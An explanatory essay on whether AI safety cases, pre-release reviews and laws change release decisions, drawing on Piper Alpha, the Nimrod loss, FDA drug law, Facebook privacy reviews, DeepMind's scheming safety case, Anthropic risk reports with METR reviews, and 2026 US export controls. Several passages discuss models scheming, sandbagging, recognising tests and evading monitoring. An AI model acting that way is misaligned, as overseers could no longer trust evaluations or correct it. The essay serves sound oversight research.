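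People could abuse a public halt rule. A rival's supporters could send in enough false complaints to stop a launch, and attackers could learn what the company monitors. To avoid this, a developer could publish a hash of its halt rule before the first stage and reveal the rule after the last. A hash is a short code computed from the text, which lets anyone confirm later that the text has not changed. Anthropic publishes hashes in its ledger for the same purpose before it reveals the details of security flaws. The rule might still be a poor one, but the company could not raise the limit from 40 to 50 undetected after seeing a result of 47.

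## Do safety cases written before release change decisions?

In a safety case, a company states what it believes about a system and why. If it does this early enough, other people can find mistakes in the reasoning before anyone uses the system. British offshore oil operators must prepare a safety case before they run a platform, and a regulator can refuse to accept it. AI companies have started publishing similar documents, but no public evidence shows that any of those discussed here stopped or delayed a release. Anthropic published its reports when people were already using the models, and the outside reviewers had no power to reject the reports.

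### What a safety case contains

An invented developer wants to sell a model that helps engineers maintain computer networks. Its safety case has four parts.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | A person without expert skills can't use this model to break into a well-defended company network. |
| Argument | To break in, an attacker must find an opening, obtain an administrator's password and spread to other machines. If the model can't help with one of these steps, the attack fails. |
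| Evidence | In 200 attempts on a practice network, the model never obtained the password. |
| Doubts that would defeat the claim | The model may have recognised the test and failed on purpose. Customers may give it better tools than the testers did. |

Engineers call such doubts defeaters. The team should answer each one with more evidence or explain why it accepts the remaining risk.

The claim is much broader than the evidence. By the formula for clean tests, 200 failures rule out success rates above about 1.5%, and only on this practice network with these tools. Suppose a reviewer asks for another 200 attempts with better tools, and the model gets the password in 12 of them. The developer could block such requests, sell only to customers it has vetted, or withhold the model. Any of these would mean the safety case had changed a decision. But the developer could also narrow the claim to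 "with the tools we tested" and launch the same model on the original date, in which case the review would have changed only the wording of the safety case.

An outsider would need dated drafts of the case and a record of the decisions made at the launch gate to tell these outcomes apart. The drafts matter because a team may discover and fix a problem while writing, before any reviewer sees the case. A case finished after release can't have changed that release, although it may affect the next model.

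### Piper Alpha and the offshore rules

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The best-known safety case rules came after the destruction of Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, which killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The leak exploded, and pipelines from neighbouring platforms kept feeding the fire.

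Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and reported in 1990. Government inspectors had visited the platform shortly before the disaster, but Cullen found their inspections too superficial to test how well the company managed safety. He wanted each operator to examine its own hazards systematically and present its reasoning to the regulator in a safety case. Regulations made this compulsory in 1992. An operator could not run an installation until the Health and Safety Executive had accepted its safety case. For a new fixed platform, the operator also had to involve the regulator early enough for its comments to affect the design.

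These rules address two weaknesses of a company's own launch review. The regulator sees the design while changes are still cheap, and it doesn't lose money by refusing approval.

It is harder to establish whether the rules saved lives. British operators reported fewer serious oil and gas leaks in later years, but much else had changed after Piper Alpha. The government had moved offshore safety to a different regulator and required emergency valves on pipelines, and companies had tightened their control of maintenance. Nobody ran a comparison in which some platforms got these other changes but not the safety case. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, complained in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that most papers on the subject offered opinions or instructions, with little data on whether safety cases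 work.

### The Nimrod and confirmation bias

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had largely prepared the Ministry of Defence's safety case for the aircraft a few years earlier.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review, reported in 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork. When BAE Systems handed over its part, about 40% of its listed hazards were still open and another 30% were unclassified. QinetiQ, the firm acting as independent adviser, supported the case without properly checking it. Haddon-Cave concluded that careful work would have identified the fire hazard and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

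NASA had similarly been too reassured by the shuttle's earlier safe flights, but its managers had to decide before each launch whether to fly. The Nimrod was already in service when its safety case was written, so a team that found a serious fault would have had to tell the air force that an aircraft it relied on every day was dangerous.

Leveson thinks the task encourages this failure. An engineer asked to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence of safety and explain away the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe. In the invented example, an engineer trying to support the claim may stop after 200 failed attacks instead of asking for better tools, as someone trying to disprove it would.

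Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod's was a bad one. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety at the University of York, use the established term "paper safety" for a case that merely rubber-stamps a system. They say a proper case comes from searching for hazards and planning how to reduce them. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but in a shorter form called "risk cases" that would direct attention to what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence later rejected that approach.

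Defenders of safety cases can reasonably blame the Nimrod failure on a badly written one, because the team did skip basic work. But if they credit every success to safety cases and blame every failure on bad writing, no accident could count as evidence against the method. It would be more useful to know how often organisations with a deadline produce bad safety cases, but good figures are lacking.

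### DeepMind's case that a model could not scheme

Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 for the internal use of its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It dealt with scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it was both as stealthy as the most skilled humans and situationally aware, meaning that it understood what it was and where it was running. DeepMind tested for both abilities and concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short.

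Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this reasoning in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases that Bloomfield had helped to create. The reviewers first read the case separately to avoid influencing one another. They then worked together to check its logic, work out how an internal model could do serious damage, and write three "counter-cases" for why the evidence did not justify deployment. They took this adversarial approach from Leveson.

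The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly and releasing its tests. They also found much missing:

- DeepMind had not defined "severe harm".
- It had not specified whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.
- It had not described the system, so the reviewers couldn't tell whether the claim covered only the model or also its tools and long-term memory.
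- It had not explained what would make the case invalid, although developers are actively trying to improve some of the abilities that the model supposedly lacked.
- It had no proof that the model wasn't sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on the tests.
- It had provided no organisational assurance, meaning evidence that the company itself develops, checks and runs its models safely.

The last gap matters because a good test result can't make up for a badly run company. Barrett and colleagues describe how staff might rely on AI so heavily that they check its work less and let their safeguards weaken, which a later, more capable model could exploit. No test of the current model would reveal this. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power never treat product tests as enough on their own.

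The reviewers also disputed DeepMind's premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a bad software release. Neither incident required stealth. However, only CrowdStrike's update met the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which was losses above $1 billion. Neither incident caused harm to humanity on a significant scale, which is how DeepMind had elsewhere described severe harm. The disagreement is largely about what counts as severe harm, which DeepMind should have defined.

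They criticized the tests more strongly. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the underlying abilities in real use. They also thought the stealth tests were less independent of one another than their number suggested.

A hypothetical example shows why independence matters. Suppose reviewers put the chance that a model has a dangerous ability at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The model then fails three tests for that ability, and each failure is three times as likely if it lacks the ability. If the tests are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 108, a chance of about 0.9%. But if a single cause, such as the model recognising that it is being tested, could explain all three failures, they count as only one. The odds then fall only to 1 to 12, a chance of about 7.7%.

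It is unclear whether DeepMind completed the case before deciding to deploy the model, or used it in the decision at all. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether it was meant to support deployment or was research. They judged it as the basis for a real deployment, which was a harsher standard than DeepMind had intended if it was research. Their review is dated April 2026, about 13 months after Gemini 2.5 Pro became publicly available, and they had no authority to reject the case.

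The six reviewers' only contact with DeepMind was a clarification before they began and a chance for the company to comment on a draft near the end. They write that with closer contact, they could have quickly rejected the safety case on problems they found early and asked for the missing information. The review took about four person-months, but they might have finished in about three weeks if they had all worked on it full-time. That is still long for a company that allows a week for testing, but short compared with the months it spends building a model.

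### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic has published a series of documents that resemble safety cases. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a very low risk of the company's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. They wrote the report as practice for obligations the company might have later. By then, Claude Opus 4, one of the models it covered, had been on sale for five months. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, had access to unredacted drafts of the report for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

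By August 2026 the reports had grown to 186 pages. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It also lists limitations that could undermine the argument, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The company rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

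Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

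A safety conclusion that depends on a model's limited capability will not last long, because developers are working to make models more capable. If the next model is more capable, Anthropic will need to rely on its evidence about monitoring and alignment, which METR found weakest. METR's agreement therefore does little to support releasing a successor.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions, so this power does not seem to have softened the criticism. But a reviewer whose client can suppress the result is in a weaker position than an offshore regulator.

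Two of METR's earlier reviews show another problem with writing the case late. In its March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk, but it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

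On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of what people had learned since the release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. A safety case is supposed to justify a release, but METR accepted this one partly because of evidence that the release itself had produced. Anthropic was expected to revise the report, which would improve the record but not change the terms on which customers had received the model.

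METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covered the same topic in the August report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had by then crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A warning that arrives almost four months late leaves little time to prepare. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for automated research since the previous report, so an outsider comparing the two reports would have to check whether the models or the standard had changed.

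### Who could have rejected Anthropic's case

Nobody outside Anthropic could reject the August report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, could have requested an outside review but had not. Even a damning review would not have required the company to stop, because it had already dropped its promise to pause. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei defended that change as necessary for flexibility. The change may have been necessary for that reason, but it also means that a failed safety case has no fixed consequence.

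The timing is partly deliberate. Anthropic's reports cover all its relevant models at a given date, and the August report included one it had not released. In June, METR (2026) said it preferred regular assessments of a whole company to judging one model when it goes on sale. Such assessments can include internal models that a safety case written for a launch would miss, but they aren't tied to a decision. Anthropic's August report does describe a review before internal deployment, and a safety case prepared for that review could change whether staff get the model.

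The reports can still influence later decisions. Before or while preparing the August report, Anthropic discovered a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons that had lasted 11 months. According to the security blogger, the company then revised its earlier assessment of that risk. A good safety case should uncover such gaps, but the public account doesn't establish that work on the report uncovered this one.

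So far, accidents have visibly affected AI companies' schedules more than safety cases have. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training after models misbehaved in 2026.

### Starting the case during development

Feakins and colleagues think AI companies use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. In established industries, engineers start the case at the beginning of development and maintain it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly written about safety cases for deployment, which rely on testing a finished model and finding nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and that passing a bird-strike test is only one part of the evidence.

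If an AI developer started its safety case earlier, the case could affect choices that are hard to reverse. The company might change its training data or methods to limit what the model learns about chemical and biological weapons. Before adopting a new design, it might consider whether the design would make the model's reasoning harder for people to read. By the time it decides whether to release the model, the company can usually only add safeguards around a model that already has the knowledge or the unreadable reasoning. OpenAI's proposal to require safety documentation before it continues a training run would start part of the safety case earlier.

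The main difficulty is that a developer can't list all of a general-purpose model's abilities before training it, whereas an engine designer knows roughly what the engine will do. Feakins and colleagues accept that frontier AI is new but argue that the older methods are still relevant, since safety engineers expect to revise a case as they learn. Their demonstration is theoretical, so it shows what such a case might look like but not whether it would make a model safer.

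Some critics doubt that developers should write structured cases yet. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that such cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a properly made case is a way of collecting evidence. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity, makes the related complaint that companies' current claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce far more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge the risk for themselves and tell which investigators were good.

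The next assessment of Anthropic, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published six weeks after Cotra's essay, showed how hard that will be. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where they have to take its judgement on trust.

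A safety case written early also needs a reviewer who didn't help write it. A safety team that develops its argument alongside the model may become attached to both, much as people did to the failing truck valve. Companies could have the team maintain the case and bring in someone new to look for flaws in it before each major decision.

The first draft of a safety case can be short. When training begins, the developer of the network model could commit in writing not to release it if testers with the best available tools get the password in more than 2 of 200 attempts. The developer could also name the person who will decide, and give a dated copy to an outside reviewer so that nobody can quietly raise the limit later.

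## Do laws and governments bring oversight forward?

When a company runs its own launch gate or writes its own safety case, its leaders can still decide to go ahead. A law can give someone outside the company the power to refuse. A 1962 American law on medicines did this and changed how companies developed drugs. The main AI laws so far mostly require frontier developers to produce documents. In 2026 the US government changed when people could use models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but it intervened when the models were finished or already on sale.

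A delayed release doesn't show that regulation has changed a product's design. Suppose a regulator must see every model 30 days before release. One developer finishes its model, hands it over and waits a month. Another learns while designing its service that the regulator will refuse any product that can't cut off a dangerous user within an hour. It builds the cut-off early, when adding it takes little work, and releases on its planned date. A count of delayed launches would include only the first developer, although the second has the safer product.

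### How the 1962 drug law changed testing

American companies have had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of a new drug's safety since 1938, after an untested medicine killed more than 100 people. But the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* explains that an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened. A company could therefore start selling a drug if FDA staff were too busy to object.

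Companies could also get drugs to patients without approval. According to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, they could distribute a drug freely to qualified investigators if they labelled it investigational. Clarke recounts in *50 Years Ago* that companies routinely sent new medicines to doctors and asked them to "try them out".

The thalidomide case shows this gap. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell the drug in the United States as a sedative. Despite intense pressure from the company, Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA reviewer, refused to approve it because Merrell had little clinical evidence, particularly about long-term toxicity. Meanwhile, Merrell distributed the drug to nearly 20,000 American patients, some of them pregnant. By the autumn of 1961, health officials abroad had linked it to severe birth defects, which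 eventually affected thousands of children worldwide. The FDA identified 17 cases in the United States. Kelsey's refusal prevented far more, but she had authority only over sales. Similarly, OpenAI's joint safety board with Microsoft could not protect the Bing users who received GPT-4 without its approval.

Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in October 1962. They made four changes that matter here:

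- Companies had to show that a drug worked as well as that it was safe, using adequate and well-controlled clinical studies by qualified experts.
- The FDA had to make a positive decision to approve a drug, normally within 180 days, so its silence no longer counted as consent.
- The agency monitored clinical studies more closely, and participants had to give informed consent, with some exceptions.
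- Companies had to keep records of harmful effects and report them promptly.

The requirement for controlled studies affected companies' work long before the approval decision, because a company has to decide at the start who will receive the drug, who will receive something else for comparison, and what to measure. According to the FDA, many companies set up rigorous research and development programmes for the first time, including the design of controlled trials.

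The FDA has an interest in praising its own law, but there is good evidence that companies had not been doing this work voluntarily. When the agency reviewed the drugs it had approved on evidence of safety between 1938 and 1962, it found about a third of them ineffective.

The law changed the design of drug trials because companies knew what evidence they would need, and the FDA could refuse a drug without losing any sales. In the earlier example, where monitoring costs 5 during design and 25 at launch, a team that is certain it will be refused without monitoring will spend the 5. But people argued for two decades about whether the law made Americans wait longer than patients elsewhere for new medicines. *Orphans in the Market* calls the law's approach to clinical trials "rigorous but costly", and dates the idea of "orphaned" drugs to the same reforms. An expensive test is hardest to justify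 for a product with few customers, and that would probably be true of AI systems too.

### Drugs approved near a deadline

In 1992 Congress tried to speed up the FDA's reviews. Drug companies began paying fees towards the cost, and the agency committed to deadlines. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90% of new drug applications within ten months, and the fees paid for about half of its $680 million budget for these reviews.

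In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, a professor at Harvard, published a study with Zucker and Avorn on whether these deadlines affected drug safety. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. They originally reported such problems in 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline and 3% of drugs approved at other times.

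The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's own records also lacked many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported his revised figures, which covered 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others.

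Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few corrections can change the result noticeably. Another possible explanation is that reviewers need longer for drugs with worrying or confusing evidence, so difficult cases reach the deadline more often. Those drugs would then have more safety problems even if the reviewers had never hurried.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, returned to the question with a larger analysis. They found that approvals piled up before deadlines and again linked time pressure to later safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that this analysis contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. With corrected data, they found that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Both sides had already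 taken positions in the dispute, as Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had answered the 2008 study.

The safety effect therefore remains unproven. The pile-up is easier to believe, and it is a reason to be cautious about any law that gives officials a fixed number of days to review an AI model. A regulator with a deadline can face the same pressure that TSB's managers created for themselves when they announced a launch date.

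### Facebook's privacy reviews

Software has also faced legally required reviews before release. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused Facebook of breaking an earlier privacy order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept new rules, which the FTC said would require the company to conduct a privacy review of every new or modified product, service or practice before introducing it.

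The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires Facebook to assess a product's risks to people's data, the safeguards against those risks, and whether users have received adequate notice. Facebook must record whether it approved the product, approved it with conditions, or rejected it. Riskier products, such as those aimed at children or using health data, need a longer report that lists other known safeguards Facebook decided against, with a reason for each.

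Facebook's compliance officers send a quarterly report to the chief executive and to an independent assessor, who examines the privacy programme every two years for 20 years. The FTC can ask for the report. These documents are close to the record of decisions that outsiders would need to judge AI companies' launch gates, but the order doesn't require Facebook to publish them.

The list of rejected safeguards could affect design, because a team that must explain in writing why it didn't collect less data has a reason to consider collecting less while still planning the product. But the order lets Facebook hold the review at any time before launch, even the day before. Facebook's own staff make the decision, and no outsider has to approve the product.

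In 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta, formerly Facebook, had not fully complied with the 2020 privacy order. According to the FTC's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Proposed Changes to the 2020 Privacy Order*, the independent assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the company's privacy programme. The agency proposed that Meta stop releasing new or modified products until an assessor was satisfied with the programme (Fortune, 2023). Meta objected strongly. The proposal would have let the assessor hold up product releases, a power the 2020 order had not granted.

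Two years later, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported from internal documents that software would soon handle up to 90% of the company's risk assessments. Previously, risk assessors had to approve a product before it could go to billions of users. Under the new system, the product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements it must meet. Before launch, the team itself confirms that it has met them. Staff would still review some projects, including some with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

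Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company judges them on other things, including how quickly they launch products. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

Meta disputed this account. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said people wrote the rules in advance, software applied them, and anything the rules did not cover went to a person. Meta also said it automated only low-risk decisions and audited the results. In October 2025 it cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, according to The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025), while keeping human review for "high or novel risk" products.

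The automated version could bring oversight forward, because a team that can learn the requirements in seconds can do so while still designing the product. A human reviewer with a long queue may not reply until the product is finished. Whether teams use the questionnaire that early depends on their incentives, and Krieger's point suggests that many will wait until they want to launch.

The order did put a review before release, and for several years that review seems to have given Meta's assessors real power over product teams. But the order let Meta decide how thorough the reviews would be. The reported documents contained one sign that a stronger law can protect a check from this kind of change. Decisions about users in the European Union, which regulates large platforms more strictly, would stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland.

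### What AI laws require before release

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act set rules for developers of the most capable AI models. None of the three laws makes these developers wait for an official to approve a model.

Lawmakers considered stronger versions of these laws. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers, before training a model, to be able to shut it down completely. That would have moved design work about as early as a law can, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version that dropped the ban and closely follows California's SB 53.

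| | Due by release | Due afterwards | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published safety framework and a report on the model, with a summary of the risk assessment | Reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | A similar framework and report | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
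| EU AI Act, with duties for these models since August 2025 and fines since August 2026 | Notice to the European Commission, tests, steps to reduce serious risks, and technical documentation | Reports of serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish documentation for a new model by the time they release it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before its model card, and xAI released Grok 4 without one. A large developer that did either in California today would risk a penalty. The law also requires companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish, which was previously voluntary. But each company still writes its own framework and chooses its own thresholds, so a company that promises little can comply easily. The law may discourage ambitious promises, because it makes them riskier to break.

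The penalty is also small. A company whose new model brings in $10 million a day would earn back a $1 million fine in less than two and a half hours. In the earlier model of late oversight, the fine barely raises *h*, the harm the company expects to bear itself. Bad publicity and later lawsuits might raise it more. The European fine is much more serious for a large company. One with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

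The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess serious risks at points during development and before release. They also agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. The office can allow another 15 working days if the company supplies an interim report straight away. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set threshold of computing power, which can happen before training ends.

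These rules have changed what companies write, as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows. It is harder to find a model that a company built differently or released later because of any of the three laws.

A separate part of the AI Act regulates the design of "high-risk" systems, including software that helps decide who receives public benefits. The supplier must build the system so that it records events automatically and so that people can oversee it effectively and stop it. The supplier must also check that the system meets these requirements before putting it on the market. A supplier that followed these rules could not have sold the invented housing office its software, which kept only a name, a date and an outcome for each applicant.

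The EU originally planned to apply these rules from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses like this one. Either way, it is too early to tell whether the rules change what suppliers build.

No regulator appears to have fined a frontier developer under these laws, so there is little enforcement to learn from. The Commission gained its power to fine such developers only in August 2026, and New York's law has not yet taken effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework called for. OpenAI denied this, and the dispute depended on how to read the company's wording.

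### The voluntary 30-day window

The US federal government had no comparable law when Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would restrict Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking abilities. President Donald Trump was due to sign an executive order on the subject on 21 May but rejected it hours before, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He signed a scaled-back version in private on 2 June, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

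Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they planned to release it to "other trusted partners", and could work with officials to choose those partners.

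All of this was voluntary. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The developer has usually finished most of the model by the time the window opens. It can still change filters, access rules and the release date, or train the model further, but it is unlikely to start again. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a law firm's briefing, advised developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for the 30 days. The order's one earlier step lets developers ask whether a model still "under development" is likely to be covered. A company that asked early enough could plan its safeguards around the answer.

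The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that the window might help agencies detect dangers earlier. It also says the window could fail if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. The order's focus on cyberattacks is a further limit, because a model that deceived its users but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

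### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, ten days after the order and three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department imposed mandatory export controls on both models because of the reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards.

The department told Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 and gave it 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American citizens, so it disabled access to the affected models worldwide. HSF Kramer describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. Until then, the government had mainly applied export controls to computer chips and related equipment.

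Anthropic negotiated rather than challenge the controls in court. On 26 June the government let it give Mythos 5 to a limited group of vetted users. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

This is the clearest case of a government changing an AI product in 2026, since the public lost access to a model for nearly three weeks and got it back with a new safeguard against the bypass. But the government intervened after release, even though Anthropic had given it a preview before the launch. According to HSF Kramer, that preview came shortly after the executive order, so officials can have had it for only about a week. Early access did not prevent the late intervention, although a full 30 days might have.

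The choice of legal power also affected what Anthropic did. Export law depends on who receives a technology and where they are from. While the controls were in force, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality. Checking nationality doesn't make a model's safeguards harder to bypass, but it would have let the company obey a similar order without blocking every user.

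Some of the harm fell on customers. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government, saying that its Canadian teams' loss of access had significantly harmed its business. A three-week launch delay would have disrupted such a company much less than suddenly losing a tool its staff already used.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, two weeks after the controls on Anthropic. It had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand. At the government's request, it began with "a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners" and told officials who those partners were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch that day. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for broad release. These details come from *The Trump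 Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical account by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

Altman's message is unusually good evidence that the government moved a date, because it records what the company would otherwise have done. There is no similar evidence that the government changed the model. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Altman's message, as quoted there, mentions a change to GPT-5.6 or its safeguards. Officials may have used the 12 days to run tests, warn the operators of important computer systems or make up their minds.

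The administration finished the voluntary framework at the beginning of August. A White House official confirmed this on 3 August but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House planned to discuss the framework with companies the next day. The White House had still not published it by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed things the public did not know, including which models the framework covered and whether companies could also share those models with foreign governments.

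Secrecy affects design because a developer can build towards a standard only if it knows what the standard is. The companies that discussed the framework with the White House may know enough to do that, but a newer competitor may not. Outsiders can't tell whether the government is asking for better safeguards or only for more time.

There are good reasons to keep some of the tests secret. A published list of hacking tests could help attackers, and a developer could train its model to pass them. But the government could publish the procedure, including who makes the decision, how long it may take and how a company can appeal, without revealing the tests.

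### Security or unaccountable licensing

The first argument for the government's actions is that the National Security Agency knows about weaknesses and attackers that a private company doesn't. Existing powers also let officials act within hours, while Congress had passed no law to deal with the problem. If a model can help criminals break into hospitals or power companies, giving defenders a few weeks to prepare may be very valuable.

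The Center for American Progress accepts part of this case. It says that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, that another administration might have done the same, and that presidents may need a clear, temporary power to restrict a model. It objects to how the administration acquired and used the power, because Congress had not explicitly authorised it to control releases and the public could not see the rules. The think tank also argues that the programme stopped being voluntary once the government had shown what it could do to Anthropic. HSF Kramer, which advises businesses, similarly warns that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky not to take part.

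Adam Conner, who wrote both the think tank's article and the October one, gives hypothetical examples of how a president could abuse such a system. Officials could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election, or hold back one company's model while clearing a rival's. The administration did have a real dispute with Anthropic. The Defense Department had designated the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic tried to limit how the military used its models, and the two were fighting in court when the export controls arrived.

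The public evidence isn't enough to establish whether that quarrel influenced the decision. The government lifted the controls after 18 days and also asked OpenAI to hold back a model. Both actions suggest that security was at least part of the motive. But Anthropic disputed that the bypass was especially dangerous. If the Commerce Department had published an explanation, other experts could have judged.

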